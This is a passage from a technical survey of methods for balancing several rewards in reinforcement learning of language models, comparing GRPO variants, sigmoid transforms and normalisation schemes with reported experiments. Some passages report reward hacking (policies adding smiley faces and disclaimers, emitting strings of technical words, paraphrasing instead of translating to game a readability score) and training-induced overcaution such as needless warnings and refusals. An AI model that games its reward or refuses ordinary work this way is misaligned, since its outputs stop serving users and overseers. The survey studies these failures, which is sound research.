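Yet a fixed threshold has worked in one experiment with two rewards. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a shape from economics, where each further unit of a good is worth less to a person who already has plenty. For a threshold τ, their transformed reward in the version they preferred is

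log(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ, and 2(r − τ) otherwise.

The slope is 2 below the threshold. Just above the threshold it is 1, and it falls to 0.33 at 2 points above and 0.2 at 4 points above, a slower decline than the log-sigmoid's. The experiment transformed only the harmlessness reward, added the raw helpfulness reward to it, and trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The threshold was 0, chosen from a small set of values by search.

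A larger Gemma model compared responses from the policy trained on the transformed reward with responses from one trained on a plain sum of the rewards. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, and the transformed reward won 75% of the others. It won 52% on helpfulness, so the gain in harmlessness did not reduce helpfulness. The policy trained on the plain sum had learned to add smiley faces and long disclaimers, even when answering a question about hot dog toppings.

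Their ablation is harder to reconcile with the idea that slopes act as weights. The table gives win rates against the plain sum, excluding ties.

| Slope below the threshold | Above the threshold | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Logarithm | 75% | 52% |
| 1 | Logarithm | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | Slope of 1 | 65% | 60% |

In the second row, the policy avoided answering questions and did far worse on helpfulness, although we would expect it to favour helpfulness because the slope of the harmlessness reward is never larger than in the plain sum. In the third row, helpfulness improved even though harmlessness has at least as much weight everywhere as in the plain sum. Perhaps the policies had moved so far during training that small changes in the reward produced quite different behaviour.

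Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider an empirically chosen threshold more principled and scalable than a reference reward for each prompt, but they did not compare the two. Their harmlessness model's offsets may have varied little on the mostly innocent prompts in the helpfulness data. A fixed threshold would be riskier with a mixture of innocent and hostile prompts.

*CSPF* (2026), a method for predicting which of two responses people prefer, includes a baseline that normalises the scores of several reward models before subtracting a reference value and applying the log-sigmoid. Normalising first prevents the reward model with the largest scores from saturating before the others. But the difference then no longer represents the log odds of beating a reference response, so the original derivation doesn't apply.

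### Preference As Reward

The log-sigmoid levels off for good responses but has no lower limit for bad ones. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid itself, which has a limit on both sides. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples M reference responses from the SFT policy and averages the estimated probabilities of beating them:

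r_PAR(x, y) = (1/M) Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m^ref)).

PAR is a softer version of Balashankar and colleagues' calibrated reward, which counts any score higher than the reference's as a win. Under PAR, a response that scores one point higher than the reference counts as 0.73 of a win.

The slope for each reference response is σ(r − r^ref) · σ(r^ref − r). It is largest when r = r^ref and approaches zero as r moves away from r^ref in either direction.

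| Score relative to the reference | Slope of the log-sigmoid | Slope of the sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The sigmoid's small slope far below the reference mostly slows learning on bad responses when there is one objective, but with several, training could stop improving the objective that most needs work. Suppose a response matches its helpfulness reference but scores 4 points below its harmlessness reference. The log-sigmoid gives harmlessness about twice the weight of helpfulness, while the sigmoid gives helpfulness 14 times the weight of harmlessness.

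The sum of several sigmoid rewards is the expected number of objectives on which a response beats its reference. A response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 therefore scores the same as one with 0.5 on both. With the log-sigmoid and β = 1, the optimal policy would favour the second by a factor of 25. Under the sigmoid, raising an objective's reference reward also no longer reliably increases that objective's weight. Raising it from the current response's reward to 4 points above nearly doubles the weight under the log-sigmoid, but cuts it by more than 90% under the sigmoid.

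Fu and colleagues tested PAR with a single reward model. They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO on a general preference dataset and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its responses with those of the SFT policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

| Reward | Win rate against SFT | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
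| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Z-score with running statistics | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward eventually produced nonsense, such as strings of impressive technical words. Fu and colleagues think large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable and lead to excessive updates. They also found that the reward model's estimated probability that a response beats the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments only up to about 0.8, which is a good reason to let the reward level off.

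The table doesn't show whether the sigmoid is better than the log-sigmoid, even for one objective. These runs used a KL coefficient of 0.005, and the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so PAR had a much stronger KL penalty relative to its reward. Raising the coefficient to 0.1 also improved the win rate with the raw reward. By contrast, Wang and colleagues compared rewards across a range of KL divergences.

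The sigmoid did much worse without subtracting the reference, but one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. PAR's benefit also depends on the training algorithm. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO with the raw reward collapsed for two of four base models, and its win rate gradually declined for a third. PAR prevented all three failures, while the fourth model, Qwen3 4B, was stable either way. Under GRPO, which has no critic, the differences were smaller, and with Qwen3 the raw reward finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 84% against 81% for PAR.

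A sigmoid can also stall training when most scores lie far from its centre. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on training video generators, applied a sigmoid to the raw outputs of networks that separate two classes of video. Most outputs were so strongly positive or negative that the sigmoid mapped them close to 0 or 1. The differences between samples almost disappeared and training stalled, so *SHIFT* kept the raw outputs and clipped the advantages instead.

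### A calibrated reward for each task

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sigmoid in a system with several reward models, but does not add rewards together on a single prompt. Its method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), sorts prompts into five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engaging the user, and handling harmful requests. Each task uses one of three reward models, for helpfulness, engagement or safety. The *calibrated reward* is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ)), where ȳ is a baseline response to the same prompt.

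The method adds the gradients from all the tasks, each multiplied by a task weight, so without calibration, a task with larger rewards would have more influence on the update. Calibration turns each reward into the probability of beating the baseline response, so every reward lies between 0 and 1 and has the same meaning on every prompt.

The baseline response can be a sample from the reference policy or an existing high-quality answer, taken from the SFT data or the preferred side of a comparison. This choice can affect the balance between tasks. When the baseline comes from the reference policy and training starts from a policy close to it, most responses initially score near the baseline, where the sigmoid is steepest. If the baseline for coding is instead an expert solution that scores 4 points above the policy's usual attempts, coding starts with a slope of 0.02 and contributes very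 little to the update.

One of CGPO's three optimisers samples several responses, keeps the best acceptable one and trains the policy to imitate it, using the calibrated reward as the weight. The sigmoid's value therefore matters here, rather than its slope. A response that beats its baseline with probability 0.9 has nine times the weight of one that does so with probability 0.1, so tasks on which the policy already does well receive more of the update.

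CGPO also checks responses with separate judges, such as unit tests for code and a classifier for needless refusals. In its policy-gradient version, a response that fails any check gets a reward of 0, whatever its reward model score. Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way and compared it with PPO on a single reward model trained on all the data. CGPO solved 76% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, without worked examples, while PPO's score had fallen to 0.6%. CGPO refused 4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 12% for PPO. However, it gave unsafe responses to 5% of adversarial prompts, compared with 3% for PPO.

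Calibration may not explain these differences, because the judges, reward models and optimiser settings also changed. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues removed the judges but kept the calibrated reward. After 180 training steps, scores on coding problems without worked examples fell sharply, much as they had under PPO.

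## Baselines taken from the current policy's own samples

An SFT response becomes easy to beat as training goes on. Many recent methods avoid this by comparing each response with others sampled from the current policy for the same prompt, so the policy serves as its own reference. The comparison removes every per-prompt offset and needs no extra samples, because training already generates those responses. But most of these methods also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each prompt and objective counts.

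### How GRPO computes an advantage

The best-known method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure for a single reward. With several rewards, the procedure is usually as follows.

1. The current policy writes a group of G responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The reward models score each response, and the weighted scores add up to a total R_i for response i.
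3. The advantage is A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R), with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.
4. Every token of response i receives the advantage A_i. A positive value makes the tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Clipping limits the change from one batch, and a KL penalty towards a frozen anchor is optional.

Here is a group of four responses with two rewards, both with a weight of 1.

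| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | +0.28 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.28 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 | +1.39 |
| D | 2 | −5 | −3 | −1.39 |

The totals have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3.61. Response A is the most helpful and C is the most harmless, but C's advantage is five times as large because harmlessness scores have five times the spread.

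Subtracting the mean mostly reduces noise. In the earlier example, a harmlessness model scored two answers about medicines −40 and −42. Without a baseline, a policy-gradient method would lower the probability of whichever answer it sampled, and only the slightly stronger effect on the second would be informative. After subtraction, the scores are +1 and −1. Shen and colleagues' contrastive rewards similarly subtract the average score of SFT responses. Once the policy has improved, however, nearly all its responses may score above that average. With a group mean, some responses always score above it and some below, unless all the scores are equal.

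Strictly, a baseline should not depend on the response it is subtracted from, and the group mean includes that response. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why this hardly matters. If b_i is the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses, then

R_i − mean(R) = ((G − 1)/G) · (R_i − b_i).

Including a response's own reward in the group mean only multiplies every advantage by 7/8 for a group of eight, which a slightly higher learning rate would offset. However, Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, find that the group mean generally does bias the gradient when training code caps the probability ratio for each token, unless the code applies a further correction. Training code uses these ratios, and usually caps them, because the software that generates responses often assigns slightly different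 probabilities from the software that trains the model.

### How the division changes the weight of each prompt

Suppose a single reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and k of the G responses pass. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's average update for the prompt is exactly

σ · (s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here s₊ is the average gradient of the log probability over the passing responses, and s₋ is the same average over the failing ones. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of the update depends on how much the rewards vary within the group. Without the division by σ, the factor is σ². The table gives both factors for groups of eight.

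| Responses that pass | Advantage of a pass | Factor with division | Factor without division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

In GRPO, an almost-decided prompt produces a smaller update than an evenly split one, though dividing by the group's standard deviation narrows the gap. When one response in a group of eight differs from the rest, the division raises the factor scaling the prompt's update from 44% to 66% of the even-split value. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes GRPO as emphasising almost-decided prompts over evenly split ones, but this is true only of the single odd response, which gets an advantage of 2.65 if it passes or −2.65 if it fails.

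Liu, Chen and colleagues call this reweighting a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over more tokens, and removing this step kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer in their experiments. If brevity is one of the objectives, dividing by length works against it.

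Whether the reweighting is a fault depends on the developer's aim. With large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average pass rate p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, so a one-point improvement counts more near 5% or 95% than near 50%. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Dropping the division by the standard deviation also shrinks the advantages. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when one response in the group passes, they shrink almost threefold for groups of 8 and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. The reward weakens by the same factor relative to any KL penalty.

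With several rewards, dividing the total reward by its spread can shift the balance between objectives that vary on different prompts. Suppose only helpfulness varies on innocent prompts, with a spread of 1, and only harmlessness varies on hostile prompts, with a spread of 5. Dr. GRPO then gives hostile prompts advantages five times as large as innocent ones, while GRPO gives both kinds advantages of the same size. On a prompt where both rewards vary, however, the division shrinks both by the same factor, so harmlessness still dominates, as in the group of four.

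### Normalising each reward before summing

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, state this dominance as a theorem. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of reward R_i over the current policy's responses to a prompt, and σ the standard deviation of the total. For large groups,

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + Σ_{j≠i} Cov(R_i, R_j)) / (σ σ_i).

The advantage is the total reward after a shift and a rescaling, neither of which affects a correlation, so the right-hand side is the correlation between R_i and the total. This is the same covariance result as for the reference policy, applied to the current one. In the group of four, the correlation with the advantage is 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.98 for harmlessness. Ichihara and colleagues prove the same formula for Dr. GRPO, so dropping the division does not correct an imbalance within a prompt.

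Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A_i = Σ_k (R_k(i) − mean(R_k)) / std(R_k).

Responses A and C now both get an advantage of +1.41, and B and D both get −1.41. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it has no effect. Unlike pooled z-scoring, the method uses only within-prompt spread, so offsets that vary between prompts can't shrink an objective's influence. With K rewards, the correlation becomes

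Corr(R_i, A) = (1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y),

where Z_i is the sum of R_i's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of all the Z_i. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested this on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of 50 actions. Three rewards had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also included −0.1 times the first. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. But the task favours normalisation. On average, all three rewards rank the actions in the same order, so there is no real trade-off between them. The best strategy is to rely on the least noisy reward, and dividing by the standard deviation moves weight towards it.

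Their translation experiments are more informative. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, which measures accuracy, and jReadability, which measures how easy the Japanese is to read. jReadability had the larger spread. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the base model's. The table shows results for two of the three models.

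| Model | Method | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate against base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | Base model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina 2.2 | Base model | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

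GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in both models. In an extreme case, the Llama model stopped translating and paraphrased the source in simple English, which jReadability scored at 0.99. For the third model, Qwen 2.5, the win rate was 53.0% with GRPO and 88.8% with MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO's two reward scores barely differed from the base model's, so the judge's preference evidently reflected improvements that neither reward measured.

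Dr. GRPO's milder result seems to conflict with the theorem, which gives it the same correlations as GRPO. The result is probably milder because training moved the policy less. GRPO, unlike Dr. GRPO, divides the advantages by the standard deviation, which makes them several times larger relative to the KL penalty when scores differ by only a few tenths. On a similar English–Chinese task, the readability score typically varied by a point or more, so the division mattered less, and Dr. GRPO did as badly as GRPO. About 70% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese after training with either method, compared with 15% before training and 6% with MO-GRPO.

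Ichihara and colleagues then fixed the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. So most of MO-GRPO's advantage on this task came from limiting the influence of a badly flawed reward.

Training also avoided the failure when the researchers estimated each reward's mean and variance only once, on older translation data, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising each group, but warn that the statistics vary between kinds of text. For the Llama model, average readability ranged from 0.43 on news to 0.74 on social media posts, while the standard deviations ranged only from 0.16 to 0.23. A developer could therefore avoid most of the problem by subtracting the group mean and dividing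 by a fixed standard deviation.

In the last experiment, on following general instructions, one reward came from a model that gives long answers higher scores, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. Dr. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 6.24 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.34. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two conflicting objectives, but it also shows a drawback of giving them equal influence. For two normalised rewards with correlation ρ, the formula gives each a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage. At ρ = −0.8 this is only 0.32, and the advantages are also smaller, so the policy has little to learn from. A developer who wanted progress on one objective would have to give it more weight.

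### Collapsed advantages and GDPO

*GDPO*, from Nvidia, reaches the same per-reward normalisation by a different argument. Its example has two pass/fail rewards and two responses per prompt. The first response always fails both checks, while the second passes one check in one group and both in another, so the total rewards are (0, 1) and (0, 2). GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. (The values would be −1 and +1 with the population standard deviation, which was used for the group of four.) Normalising each reward first gives ±0.71 for the first group and ±1.41 for the second, so passing both checks produces a stronger signal than passing one.

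This collapse would also happen with a single reward scored 0, 1 or 2. Dropping the division is enough to separate the two groups, which then get advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. For larger groups or more rewards, *GDPO* counts how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. Dropping the division adds only a few sets, while normalising each reward separately adds many.

More distinct values are not always better. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) proves that with continuous rewards, GRPO can't distinguish two responses that have the same total and the same competing responses. A developer who chose the weights as exchange rates would want this, because equal totals then mean equally good responses. It is a fault only if the raw totals don't express the intended trade-off.

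Separate normalisation also leaves some ties in place. With equal weights, it can't distinguish three responses that each pass exactly one of two checks, although *GDPO* uses this example to argue that it can. If the first two responses pass the first check and the third passes the second, the normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel when added. *GD²PO* (2026) criticises the method on similar grounds, because adding the normalised rewards still produces a single number and makes training vulnerable when they conflict.

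The full method, also called GDPO, has one more step than MO-GRPO. After adding the weighted, normalised rewards, it takes the sums over the whole batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The sum of K uncorrelated normalised rewards has a standard deviation of about √K, so without this step adding more rewards would make the updates larger. The step doesn't change the balance between objectives because it uses the same divisor for the whole batch. Some runs without it failed to converge.

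The first experiment trained Qwen 2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correctly formatted responses, while GDPO averaged 32.8% and 80.7%. GDPO's gains were smaller at 3 billion parameters. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

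The reweighting of prompts is a likely cause of that last result, since the balance within a prompt is the same with or without the division and can't explain it. When all the responses in a group are equally correct and only their format differs, GRPO turns the format difference into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, that advantage stays small compared with the advantages on prompts where correctness varies by several points.

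The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
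| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Before training, between 71% and 92% of the responses were too long. GRPO and GDPO both lost some accuracy in exchange for shorter responses, but GDPO lost less. On easier tests the two were often within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so any difference in their spreads came from pass rates rather than arbitrary scales.

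On programming problems, with rewards for passing tests and for short correct answers, GDPO's pass rates were 1 to 3 points higher than GRPO's on four test sets. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs were shorter and had fewer bugs. On one test set, Taco, 10.6% of GDPO's responses were too long and 28% had bugs, compared with 14.7% and 30% for GRPO.

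Ye and colleagues found a much larger effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images. They rewarded accuracy, coverage of a reference caption, and language quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With separate normalisation, the model's score on DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, rose from 43.3 to 52.0. With ordinary GRPO it fell to 38.0, and the captions shrank to less than half the length of those from the full method. They attribute the failure to GRPO's difficulty in learning from several rewards with different dynamics. Dominance by one reward could also explain it, because rewards with the same range can have different spreads.

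In speech synthesis, *FlowTTS-GRPO* found that sound quality improved too fast relative to speaker similarity without normalisation. It also tested different weights after normalising. With a sound-quality weight of 0.2, the sound-quality score stayed near its starting level. With a weight of 1, it rose quickly and slowed progress on similarity. The final weights were 0.4 for sound quality and 1 each for similarity and intelligibility. Normalisation made the weights easier to interpret in this case, but choosing them still required experiments.

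### How equal the influence really is

Normalising each reward gives every reward the same variance within a group, but it does not give every objective the same influence.

Overlapping rewards count the same quality more than once. Suppose two of three rewards are identical and the third is independent. Each identical reward has Z = 1, the independent one has Z = 0, and Y = 2. The identical rewards each have a correlation of 2/√5 = 0.89 with the advantage, and the third has 1/√5 = 0.45. For Gaussian rewards, the quality measured twice gains twice as many standard deviations as the quality measured once. A developer who notices the overlap can halve the pair's weights, which makes all three correlations 0.71. Partial overlap is harder to spot, for example between a reward model for general quality and a checklist of specific requirements.

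**Rare passes and failures.** If only one of eight responses passes a check, it gets an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65 from that reward, while passing a check that half the group passes gives an advantage of 1. With equal weights on the two checks, a response that passes only the rare one therefore outranks a response that passes only the evenly split one. This can be useful for safety, because a single dangerous response among eight gets −2.65. The largest possible advantage from one reward is √(G − 1), which grows with the group size G and reaches 7.9 in a group of 64.

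Many groups, however, contain no example of a rare failure. If the policy passes a safety check 95% of the time, all eight responses pass in 66% of groups, and the safety reward contributes nothing in those groups. We calculate from Bay and Yearick's formulas that separate normalisation in groups of eight delivers 93% of the large-group update at a pass rate of 50%, but only 54% at 95%. In standardised terms, a check with a 50% pass rate therefore has 1.7 times the influence of the safety check. With an unnormalised sum the ratio would be 2.3, so normalisation removes less than half of the excess over equal influence. Matching the large-group update to within 5% at a pass rate of 95% would take 69 responses per prompt.

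Both z-scoring with fixed statistics and group normalisation amplify the noise in a reward that barely varies. Group normalisation also amplifies noise on every prompt where a group's scores are nearly equal, even if the reward varies widely on other prompts. If scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, group normalisation raises that to about 1. Ichihara and colleagues' code adds 0.0001 to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but that reduces this noise by only 1%.

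Random noise averages out over many prompts and mainly slows learning, but a small systematic preference accumulates. For example, the harmlessness model might score a cake recipe 0.01 points higher when it includes an allergy warning, and score a refusal 5 points higher than a full answer on a hostile prompt. Group normalisation makes the two differences equally large, so training would push the policy as strongly to add warnings to recipes as to refuse hostile requests. This could produce the kind of exaggerated caution that Anthropic's early helpful and harmless models showed.

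The exchange rate between objectives also changes from prompt to prompt. In the recipe example, a point of harmlessness counts 500 times as much on the recipe prompt as on the hostile one, so no weighted sum with fixed weights describes what a policy trained this way learns to maximise.

Using one divisor per reward for the whole batch avoids inflating small differences within a nearly constant group. *FlowTTS-GRPO* divides by the standard deviation over all the samples in a batch, but that includes differences between prompts, which distort the balance between rewards, as they do in pooled z-scoring. Averaging the within-group variances over the batch and dividing by the square root of that average avoids this distortion.

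### Quantiles and whitening in RDPO

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, try to correct both the uneven advantages and the double counting. They developed their method, RDPO, at the Chinese company Meituan for its LongCat-Flash model. The training combined four tasks. The rewards were correctness and length for both mathematics and programming, rule-based checks and a rubric for instruction following, and length, a rubric and a reward model for writing.

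The length reward uses a second reference policy, the base model. A response gets the full score if it is no longer than the base model's average successful response to that prompt, and a lower score if it is longer. The current group then determines how much a difference in the length score counts.

RDPO's first step replaces z-scores with a kind of quantile. For each reward, it sorts the group's scores and computes the gaps between neighbours,

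gap_j = log(1 + (r_{j+1} − r_j) / (β s)),

where s is the distance between the reward's 25th and 75th percentiles in the batch and β here controls how strongly the logarithm compresses large gaps. It divides the gaps by their sum, uses them to place the responses along a scale of quantiles, and converts each quantile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. An outlier still ranks first, but can no longer take most of the group's total advantage. Bai, Liu and colleagues report that a single response dominated the update less often than with GDPO's z-scores.

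This step doesn't solve the noise problem, because dividing the gaps by their sum stretches any group over the full scale, however small the differences between its scores. Eight harmlessness scores that differ by hundredths of a point would still receive full-sized advantages.

The second step, *whitening*, reduces double counting. RDPO keeps a running estimate Σ of the covariance matrix of the normalised rewards, multiplies each response's vector of rewards by Σ^(−1/2), and adds up the entries. The transformed rewards are uncorrelated and have equal variances, to the extent that the estimate is accurate. RDPO does this separately for each task because different tasks use different rewards.

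For two rewards z₁ and z₂ with equal variances of 1 and correlation ρ, the result is simply

(z₁ + z₂) / √(1 + ρ).

Whitening therefore leaves the balance between two rewards unchanged and only rescales their sum. Three of the four LongCat-Flash tasks have exactly two rewards, so for these tasks whitening mostly changes how much each one counts relative to the others. It multiplies a task's advantages by 0.75 when the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, and by 2.24 when the correlation is −0.8. When two rewards almost cancel, much of their sum may be noise, which whitening then amplifies.

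With three rewards, whitening does change the balance, but it only partly equalizes the rewards' correlations with the advantage. In the earlier case of two nearly identical rewards and an independent one, the correlations become 0.82, 0.82 and 0.58, compared with 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45 under GDPO. If they were equal, all three would be 0.71. Olaleye and colleagues' whitening method removes shared variation for the same reason, and their mathematics run showed the risk of this when two rewards are almost identical.

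Bai, Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on a smaller model from the same family. IFEval measures instruction following, AIME measures mathematics, and the last column shows results on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers.

| Method | IFEval | AIME 2024 | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 72.6 | 59.6 | 30.1 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 60.2 | 26.1 |
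| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 24.0 |
| GDPO with quantiles | 81.7 | 59.7 | 27.5 |
| GDPO with whitening | 81.3 | 60.3 | 25.2 |
| RDPO (both) | 83.6 | 60.4 | 21.5 |

RDPO was best at following instructions and worst at creative writing. On creative writing, each of its two steps alone did better than GDPO, but the two together did worse. Creative writing is the only task with three rewards, so it is the task where whitening can most easily change their balance.

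The large model showed the opposite pattern. LongCat-Flash scored 89.0% on the creative-writing test after RDPO, compared with 82.5% after GRPO and 70.6% before training. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, RDPO reached 76.1% and GRPO 65.8%. Results in mathematics and programming were mixed, and the two methods differed by at most three points. Bai, Liu and colleagues report no GDPO run at this scale, so the gains over GRPO could come entirely from normalising the rewards separately rather than from quantiles or whitening.

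## How the balance between objectives shifts during training

GDPO and RDPO give objectives comparable advantages at each training step, but models can still learn some behaviours much faster than others. A reward that is almost at its maximum keeps its full share of the update wherever its scores still vary. Several methods therefore adjust the balance during training. Each measures progress against a threshold, a fixed range, the gradients or the recent variability of the rewards.

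### Easy objectives and conditioned rewards

*GDPO* shows the problem in a mathematics experiment that rewarded correct answers and staying within a length limit. Under both GRPO and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B learned to be brief within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO, and under GRPO it began declining again after about 400 steps.

With the 7-billion-parameter model and a correctness weight of 1, lowering the length weight from 1 clearly relaxed the length limit only at 0.25. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long responses on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points.

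One possible reason is that the optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing an independent check by e^(w/β). Suppose that 14% of responses are short enough before training, as on AIME, and that w/β is 20 at full weight. The optimal policy then almost never exceeds the length limit at full weight, and exceeds it 0.03% of the time at half weight and 4% of the time at a quarter. Once a reward is close to its maximum, its weight has to fall a long way before the behaviour changes much.

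*GDPO* recommends a *conditioned reward* instead, which gives the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold. In this experiment, a response received the length reward only if it was short and correct, so a short wrong answer no longer scored the same as a long correct one. The table compares the results with the earlier ones on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model, which started at 55.4% accuracy with 85.6% of its responses too long.

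| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditioned | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Conditioned | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditioned reward, GDPO improved on the original accuracy and still removed most of the over-long responses. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses, which made the weight easier to use. One drawback is that wrong answers earn no reward for being short. This probably explains why 12.3% of responses were too long on AIME but only 1.4% on MATH, an easier test.

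Conditioning the length reward on correctness also makes it partly a reward for correctness. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct and, independently, 10% are short enough. The conditioned reward then correlates at 0.69 with brevity and 0.23 with correctness. Once 90% of responses are short enough, the correlations are 0.30 and 0.90. So as the policy learns to be brief, the conditioned reward increasingly favors correctness over brevity, even though the weights stay the same.

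This method uses the threshold as its reference, which is easy to set when the hard reward is pass/fail. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have a different offset for each prompt, so a single threshold would be strict on some prompts and lenient on others.

*What Broke & Why* also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness, after four runs with separately normalised rewards failed to beat a baseline that did this. The runs are only weak evidence against separate normalisation, since one was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

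### Discounting an objective as it saturates

An objective is in a state of *saturation* when its reward is already near its upper bound. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of such objectives automatically. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each reward within the group, as GDPO does, and then replaces the weight w_k with

w_k · (1 − s_k)^γ, where s_k = (mean reward − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

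The mean covers all responses in the current batch, while the developer fixes the minimum and maximum in advance. The exponent γ controls how strongly the method discounts a saturated objective, and setting γ = 0 gives GDPO. Suppose the length and correctness rewards both range from 0 to 1, and a batch averages 0.95 on length and 0.45 on correctness. With equal w_k and γ = 1, the weights are 0.05 and 0.55, so correctness counts 11 times as much as length.

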